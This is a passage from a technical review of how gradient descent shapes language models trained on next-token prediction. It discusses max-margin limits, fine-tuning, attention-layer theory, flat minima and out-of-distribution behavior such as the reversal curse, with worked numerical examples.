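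Wang and colleagues suggest instead that predictable tokens come to dominate the optimization. This seems less likely, because the cross-entropy gradient on the correct token's logit shrinks toward zero as the token's probability approaches one. The gradient has a size of 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.8 at a probability of 0.2. Even if half of all tokens had a probability of 0.99 and only a quarter had a probability of 0.2, the first group's total gradient would be much smaller. Hiding some of the predictable tokens in the input, as Wang and colleagues propose, did delay the decline, but it may work for the same reason as the random replacements by Chen and colleagues.

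### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model on example responses to prompts. They usually apply cross-entropy only to the response, and often make several passes over the data. The context of each response token is the whole prompt plus the response so far. If no prompt occurs twice, each context has only one next token in the sample (it is one-hot), so the sample's floor is exactly zero. The short opening contexts that cause conflicts in pretraining don't matter here because the loss excludes prompt tokens.

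If a prompt occurs with several different responses, the training loss has a positive floor. With four equally frequent responses, the floor is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, per response. For responses of 200 tokens, this is only 0.007 nats per token, and all of it falls on the tokens where the responses diverge. At every other position, the next-token distribution is still one-hot. The dataset is mostly separable, but the pure max-margin theorem doesn't apply to it.

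Capacity is rarely an obstacle. Ten thousand responses of 200 tokens contain 2 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 14,000 bits per token. Even if developers freeze the model and train only 20 million added weights, those weights could store 36 bits per token, far more than the unpredictable part of ordinary text requires.

The source is still noisy, however, because most questions can be answered well in many ways. The data record one of these answers, and in the max-margin limit the model would assign all its probability to that wording.

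A few passes don't take a model anywhere near this limit. Suppose a response token starts at a probability of 0.5, and the first pass raises its log-odds by 1. Later passes raise them by less, in proportion to the probability that is still missing:

| Passes | Probability of the recorded token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.017 |
| 300 | 0.998 | 0.0017 |

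These figures are only an illustration because real tokens share weights, but the loss falls as slowly as the theory predicts. After three passes, the model may rank nearly all recorded tokens first while still assigning them probabilities well below one. When it first separates the sample, its weights still mostly reflect pretraining.

In the max-margin theorem, the starting point is negligible, but in fine-tuning the starting point is the pretrained model. If fine-tuning changes the weights by 1% of their starting length, their direction turns by at most 0.6 degrees. If the change lies along the max-margin direction, at a right angle to the starting weights, it must be almost six times as long as those weights to bring the model within 10 degrees of that direction. Ordinary fine-tuning can't produce a change that large, because growth is logarithmic. Repeated passes do harm much earlier,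 by making the model too confident in the recorded responses.

Continued pretraining offers some evidence on repetition, though it trains models on whole documents rather than responses to prompts. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 34.5% to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 40.6%. Extra weight decay didn't help here. With the smaller dataset in the study by Wang and colleagues, accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs. Both results suggest that a pretrained model can train on new material several times before its performance drops.

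Calibration after fine-tuning is harder to judge. The comparison of Mistral 7B versions by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to push a model close to certainty. But comparing finished models can't show after how many passes calibration starts to fail. Developers could find out by recording, after each pass, the share of response tokens that the model ranks first and its calibration on new prompts. If calibration gets worse while many response tokens are still not ranked first, separation can't be the cause.

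## What is known when the whole network is trained

Thrampoulidis's theorem about the finite and growing parts of the weights keeps the context embeddings fixed. When the whole network is trained, the loss is no longer convex, so gradient descent might not reach the loss floor even if the network could. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a single attention layer, where the loss can stay convex, or by assuming that the loss goes to zero. Others train whole transformers on artificial data. None of this work proves where a full transformer ends up when trained on text with conflicting continuations.

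### One attention layer

An attention layer scores each position in the context using the token there and the last token of the context. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the layer outputs the average of the token embeddings under these weights. In *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained the parameters that produce the scores and kept the token embeddings and the output layer fixed. The embedding of a context still changes during training because the attention weights change.

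Their main theorem assumes that the next token already occurs somewhere in the context. It also matches the output layer to the token embeddings, so that the total attention on a token's copies acts as its predicted probability. In effect, the model can only copy. But there is no separability assumption, and the same context can have different continuations. If token $v$ occurs $n_v$ times in the context and has the score $s_v$, the loss on an example with next token $y$ is

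$$-\log \frac{n_y\, e^{s_y}}{\sum_v n_v\, e^{s_v}}$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy with a softmax over the tokens in the context, which is why it is convex.

To describe the limit, Li and colleagues draw a token-priority graph for each possible last token. For every training example that ends in that token, they draw an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the context. An arrow means the example pushes the first token's score above the second's. Two tokens are in a cycle if the arrows lead from each to the other, possibly through other tokens. If an arrow leads from one token to another and no path leads back, the first token has priority.

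For example, suppose the context "doctor lawyer run" occurs three times, always followed by "doctor", and "lawyer doctor run" occurs once, followed by "lawyer". The first context gives arrows from "doctor" to "lawyer" and "run", and the second gives arrows from "lawyer" to "doctor" and "run". "Doctor" and "lawyer" form a cycle, and both have priority over "run".

This attention layer has no information about word order, so it treats both contexts identically. The average loss is therefore the same as in the earlier example, where "doctor" followed one context three times, "lawyer" once and "run" never. The finite part of the scores is again the gap of ln 3 between "doctor" and "lawyer", which the cycle keeps from growing. The growing part again lowers "run" relative to both, so attention converges to 0.75 on "doctor", 0.25 on "lawyer" and zero on "run". If we remove the single "lawyer" example,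 the cycle disappears. The scores of "doctor", "lawyer" and "run" then grow in the direction (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) with no finite part, and all the attention goes to "doctor".

In general, the growing part solves a support vector machine problem on the graph:

$$\min_W \|W\| \quad\text{such that}\quad s_i - s_j = 0 \ \text{ in a cycle}, \qquad s_i - s_j \ge 1 \ \text{ if } i \text{ has priority over } j$$

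Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent turns the weights toward this solution from any starting point, and that the component of the weights that distinguishes tokens within cycles converges to a unique finite optimum. If no token has priority over any other, the rest of the weights keep their starting values.

The finite part doesn't have to match any frequencies, so the theorem needs no counterpart to NTP-compatibility. In this respect it is closer to Ji and Telgarsky's result for two labels. A cycle can even arise among contexts that contain different words and have only one continuation each:

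| Context | Next token | Attention on the next token in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor run" | "doctor" | 0.62 |
| "lawyer run" | "run" | 0.38 |
| "doctor lawyer run" | "lawyer" | 0.38 |

The first example requires "doctor" to score above "run", the second "run" above "lawyer", and the third "lawyer" above "doctor". No set of scores can satisfy all three, so the weights stay finite. The sample's loss floor is zero, but the loss converges to 0.80 nats, barely below the 0.83 nats from attending equally to every token. One-hot contexts therefore don't guarantee a max-margin limit here either.

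In experiments on 100 random datasets with a vocabulary of six tokens, the weights had a correlation of about 0.987 with the predicted direction after 4,000 steps. The finite part was within 0.01 of its predicted value.

The assumptions are far from realistic. Matching the output layer to the token embeddings requires at least as many embedding dimensions as there are tokens, but real vocabularies are usually many times larger than the embedding dimension. The result also depends on convexity. When Li and colleagues used squared loss or a more general fixed output layer, gradient descent could end up in different directions, so even for a single layer, the training data don't always determine the limit. The weights then agreed better with a graph of the tokens that attention had selected than with the graph of correct next tokens. With squared loss, attention settled on one token per sequence.

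### Data with one fixed successor per token

Huang, Liang and Yang (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction*, first train the layer that turns tokens into predictions, using only single-token contexts. They then freeze that layer and train attention on all contexts. Both layers converge to max-margin directions.

Huang and colleagues make a strong assumption about the data by requiring that the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero. Because every opening stretch of a training text counts as a context, including its first token alone, each token must have one fixed successor. They also require that no two tokens share a successor, although the loss can approach zero without this condition. In longer contexts, the next token has to be the successor of some token in the context, and the last token determines which one.

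Their example has four tokens, for subject, verb, object and punctuation mark, and four training texts:

- subject, verb, object, punctuation
- verb, object, punctuation
- object, punctuation, punctuation
- punctuation, subject, verb

A subject's successor is a verb, a verb's is an object, an object's is a punctuation mark, and a punctuation mark's is a subject. After "object, punctuation", the next token is another punctuation mark, so attention has to select the object rather than the last token.

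This assumption removes every conflict from the data, but it also limits how varied the data can be. If each token is determined by the ones before it, then the first token determines the entire text, and the dataset can contain only one continuation for each opening token, as in the example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it could have at most 50,000 distinct texts, not counting shorter versions of the same ones. One document that begins "The doctor" and another that begins "The lawyer" are enough to violate the assumption. In real text, conflicts are most common in short contexts like these.

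The data's token-priority graphs have no cycles. Huang and colleagues also exclude what they call confused tokens, which have higher priority than one token and lower priority than another. For each last token, attention then only has to separate higher-priority tokens from lower-priority ones. Tokens never compared under that last token during training get a score of zero, between the two groups. For instance, given the new context "subject, punctuation", the trained model attends to the subject and predicts a verb. Huang and colleagues consider this sensible but note that the same rule can give less desirable continuations in other cases.

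The analysis uses normalized gradient descent, which gives every update the same length however small the gradient is. The weights grow in proportion to the number of steps $t$, so the loss falls exponentially. One minus the cosine of the angle to the max-margin direction shrinks at least as fast as $(\log t)/t$ for the first layer and $(\log t)^2/t$ for attention. This is much faster than the logarithmic convergence of ordinary gradient descent, but it depends on the data having no conflicts. On the original "doctor" and "lawyer" sample, fixed-length steps would keep jumping back and forth across the optimal logit gap of ln 3.

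### Examples of different lengths

*Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) extends max-margin theory to models that apply the same weights repeatedly. A linear state space model updates a hidden state with the same matrix at every token. A linear autoregressive model computes a new token as a weighted sum of earlier ones, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

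The paper still assumes separability. Its first assumption is that the training loss goes to zero, which can't happen if the same input appears with different labels. Each example has a single label, +1 or −1. For the autoregressive model, the training signal is the sign of the output after a set number of steps, so the model doesn't learn to predict each next token.

The new part is that scores grow at different rates for examples of different lengths. With a single weight $w$, an example that needs one step has a score proportional to $w$, and one that needs three steps has a score proportional to $w^3$. At $w = 5$ and an input of 1, the exponential loss gives the first example a coefficient of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and the second a coefficient of $e^{-125}$, which is below $10^{-54}$, so the longer example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. In the limit, the examples whose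 scores grow slowest determine the margin, and the others only have to be on the correct side of the boundary.

With many weights, the highest-degree terms of the margin can cancel along the direction in which the weights grow. Katzhendler and colleagues call the highest power that remains the effective degree. In one of their examples, the margin is a polynomial of degree four but grows only in proportion to the length of the weight vector. The effective degree can also depend on where training starts. Assuming that the effective degree is well defined and that the direction of the weights converges, they prove that the limit satisfies the KKT conditions of a max-margin problem.

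Katzhendler and colleagues relax a condition in Cai and colleagues' theorem for nearly homogeneous networks, which requires the loss to become small enough relative to the size of the weights. For polynomial models, they showed that this condition forces every effective degree to equal the full degree, and they gave a case where the loss goes to zero but the condition never holds. In experiments with one, three and five autoregressive steps, the examples with the lowest effective degree ended up with clearly positive margins, as their theorem predicts. If something similar happened in language models, short examples would have a disproportionate influence on the limit, but short contexts in text are also the most likely to conflict.

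### Transformers that learn meaning before labels

Zhao and colleagues trained whole transformers, including the embeddings, on artificial data where every context is one-hot. In the simplest of their three languages, each input consists of an ID number, a shade of a color and a variant of a shape. For example, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". Two colors and four shapes give 8 labels, each with 100 examples. Every ID occurs only once, so no context repeats.

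When labels are balanced and the training loss goes to zero, theory predicts an arrangement called neural collapse. All examples with the same label get the same last-layer representation, and the representations of different labels are equally far apart. For example, the label "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

To see whether the networks reached this arrangement, Zhao and colleagues calculated the inner product of the last-layer representations for every pair of examples. They used the Pearson correlation to compare the resulting 800 × 800 table with two reference tables. The semantic table contains the number of attributes that two examples share (0, 1 or 2), and the label-only table contains 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 otherwise.

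The largest network grouped the examples by color and shape at epoch 30 but had moved toward the label-only arrangement by epoch 10,000. In the early phase, some networks had a correlation close to 1 with the semantic table. The larger networks showed both phases most clearly, so a lack of dimensions can't explain the early grouping.

The two reference tables correlate at 0.71 because pairs with the same label have the highest value in both. Even a fully collapsed network would therefore score 0.71 on the semantic measure. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels and found the same rise and fall, so the overlap cannot explain it.

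They also analyzed a simpler model that adds up one vector per token and scales the sum to length one. If the initial predictions are roughly uniform, the first gradient step changes the representations of all labels approximately in proportion to

$$W\,(I + m\,B^{\top}B)$$

where $W$ contains the output vectors of the labels, $m$ is the number of examples per label and each entry of $B^{\top}B$ counts the attributes that two labels share. With $m = 100$, the step pushes a red circle toward the "red circle" output vector with weight 201, toward "red square" and "blue circle" with weight 100 each, and toward "blue square" with weight 0. All red examples train the same color vector, while only one example trains each ID vector. In the previous section's example of a thousand contexts, the shared weight likewise settled long before the separate ones.

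If gradient descent reaches a global minimum in this simplified model, the representations collapse completely. But without the scaling to length one, semantic structure survives even at convergence. Collapse to label-only representations therefore depends on the architecture as well as on one-hot labels.

The other two languages are closer to real text. One uses sentence templates in which the categories of the subject and verb restrict the object, and some categories are much more common than others. The other uses nested phrases, where a word's position in a tree determines whether its category carries over to the next word. Both showed the same early semantic phase. In the nested language, this phase peaked later, and faint semantic groups remained at epoch 10,000, especially in narrow networks.

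These experiments suggest that a limit theorem can be a poor description of a network that stops training early. In the color and shape language, each epoch is one update on all 800 examples, so the semantic grouping at epoch 30 took just 30 updates. A description based only on the limit would miss most of what the network had learned about its inputs by then. Theory about early stopping for linear classifiers is consistent with this, since they also learn shared structure first.

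How far this carries over to language models is unclear. The networks train on the same data for thousands of epochs, whereas pretraining mostly uses fresh text. Each example has a single prediction target, so the data lack the short contexts at the start of real documents, where the same words can have different continuations. In the first language, color and shape fully determine the label, so the networks never have to fit a continuation that occurred by chance. The nested language is closer to a noisy source because its rule determines the category of the next word but not the word itself. In that language, grouping by category would help on new text, whereas the later separation by exact word probably reflects chance in the sample. But the study didn't measure how the two phases affect predictions on new text.

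### Networks with the same loss

Two networks with losses very close to the source's floor must make almost the same predictions on typical text, but their weights and internal representations can be very different. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examines which of these networks training tends to produce. Its experiments use masked language modeling, where the network predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides, so they are only indirect evidence about next-token prediction.

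To know the floor exactly, they generated unlimited text from three known sources: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model, and an existing language model called OPT. They then tested what each network's representations were good for, mostly with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on top of the frozen network. For the grammar, the task was to identify hidden symbols at certain places in a sentence's parse tree. The results for two such tasks were:

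| Network | Pretraining loss (floor 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to hurt the probe | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two rows are transformers of the same design with 235 million parameters. The lookup table is a hypothetical network that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities. It reaches the loss floor exactly but does worst of the three on both tasks. During normal training, accuracy also kept rising after the loss had leveled off. Larger networks did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov data and 2.0 on the OPT text.

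Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the flatness of the minimum, meaning how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from it. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

"Doctor" and "lawyer" show how training can prefer flat minima. Let the logit gap be the product $ab$ of two weights, as in a tiny two-layer network. Every pair with $ab = \ln 3$ gives "doctor" its correct probability of 0.75. The trace at such a minimum is $0.1875\,(a^2+b^2)$, so it is 0.41 if both weights are 1.05, but 3.01 if $a = 4$ and $b = 0.27$. Gradient descent on the whole sample stops at whichever of these minima it reaches. If each step instead uses one example with step size $\eta$, the update changes the imbalance between the weights to exactly

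$$(a^2 - b^2)\,(1 - \eta^2 s^2)$$

where $s$ is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the gap. At the minimum, $s$ is −0.25 for "doctor" and 0.75 for "lawyer", so $s^2$ averages 0.1875. The imbalance halves about every 370 steps for $\eta = 0.1$ and about every 37,000 steps for $\eta = 0.01$. The weights slowly drift toward the flattest minimum even though the predictions barely change.

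The average of $s^2$ also equals the curvature of the loss at the minimum, which is no coincidence. For cross-entropy on a source that the model matches exactly, the covariance of the gradient noise always equals the Hessian. Liu and colleagues use this identity to argue that small-batch gradient descent on fresh text drifts toward minima with a smaller trace, over a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$. **This bias needs a positive floor, because otherwise the gradient noise would vanish along with the loss, whereas the max-margin bias needs a floor of zero.**

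Thrampoulidis objects that the theory doesn't cover cross-entropy. The proof relies on a corollary from earlier work that, according to Thrampoulidis, applies only to regression with scalar labels. The theory also doesn't cover sparse supports, where some tokens never follow a context, because there are then no finite minima for the weights to drift along.

The second problem seems harder to repair. The example with $ab$ uses cross-entropy and shows the predicted drift, so the mechanism is real in at least one case, whether or not the general proof holds. But that example has only two words, and both follow the context. If "run" were in the vocabulary and never followed the context, its logit would fall forever and the assumptions about the minima would fail. Liu and colleagues' hidden Markov data have the same problem, because their block structure makes some tokens impossible in some contexts.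 A theory for real text would probably have to combine drift in the finite part of the weights with growth in the rest.

The measurements don't depend on the proof. On another grammar task, the normally trained network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the network trained to do badly. As the networks grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. The trace kept falling after the loss leveled off. However, these are correlations, and the networks were trained with AdamW, while the theory is about plain stochastic gradient descent.

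Flatness also isn't enough to make a representation useful. In the $ab$ example, the flat and sharp minima each represent the context by a single number. The numbers differ in size, but a linear probe could use either equally well. Liu and colleagues prove a connection between flatness and usefulness in the special case of an artificial language of matching brackets with one bracket hidden. A network can find the hidden bracket by counting, or it can fit the answers with many random features. The flattest solution uses counting, and this carries over to strings where the brackets don't match. The proof uses squared loss, and the visible brackets always determine the hidden one, so it is of little help in understanding conflicting text.

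### Behavior that the loss doesn't determine

Networks that fit the training distribution equally well can differ even more in their predictions outside it than in their representations. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that a loss near its minimum can't explain how a language model behaves there, because KL divergence weights each context by how often it occurs. A context that never occurs has no weight, so two models can both have zero KL divergence from the source and still continue that context in completely different ways.

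Researchers trained a transformer on strings in which some a's are followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules. There are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it can't occur in training, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the model obeys the first rule when completing it. The trained transformer still made the numbers equal in 43.7% of such cases, averaged over 20 runs, compared with 0% at initialization.

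Reizinger and colleagues trained two more versions with an extra objective, one on helpful completions of impossible prompts and one on misleading completions. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates, so the loss doesn't determine how often a model follows the rule. The original version's rate of 43.7% must therefore come from the implicit bias of the architecture and the training algorithm. The experiment doesn't identify which part of the training procedure is responsible.

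The argument still works if the prompts are merely rare, so it applies even if a model with softmax outputs gives every string some probability and a large corpus contains nearly every kind of prompt. Suppose one sequence in a million contains a certain kind of prompt, and the source gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. A model that swaps these two probabilities ranks the wrong answer first every time. Its KL divergence is 1.76 nats on those prompts but less than 0.000002 nats averaged over all sequences, which is too small for any realistic measurement of the loss to detect.

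Reizinger and colleagues use the same construction to prove a result about in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work had shown that when the source is a mixture of hidden Markov models, a model with exactly the right probabilities learns in context, given enough examples. But for any positive KL divergence, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, some model within that divergence of the source gives the wrong answer. Long prompts of this form are so rare that errors on them add almost nothing to the KL divergence. The proof shows that such models exist, but it does not show that training would find one.

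Two models with identical predictions everywhere can change differently under further training. In the $ab$ example, the flat minimum and the sharp one both give "doctor" a probability of 0.75. If the true frequency then changes, the first small gradient step on the new data moves the logit gap in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is about 7.3 times as large at the sharp minimum as at the flat one.

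Max-margin theory can sometimes predict behavior that the loss doesn't determine, provided that each prompt has one right answer. Language models trained on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob" often can't say who Bob's wife is, a failure known as the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyzed this failure in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, training the two matrices that turn the prompt into a prediction. In this setting, gradient descent favors the matrix product with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that give every correct answer a margin of at least 1.

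When the training data contains only forward statements, the max-margin solution gives every candidate wife the same score. Ma and colleagues then added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. The new max-margin solution gives the correct wife the highest score. When they fine-tuned a pretrained billion-parameter model on such data, its success rate on reversed questions rose from almost zero to 50%.

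Ordinary fine-tuning is far too short to have brought the fine-tuned model close to a max-margin solution. The analysis assumes embeddings in which "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband", and it covers only prompts with a single correct answer. If the data listed two friends for "Alice's friend is", no weights could give each of them a margin over the other, so the max-margin problem would have no solution.
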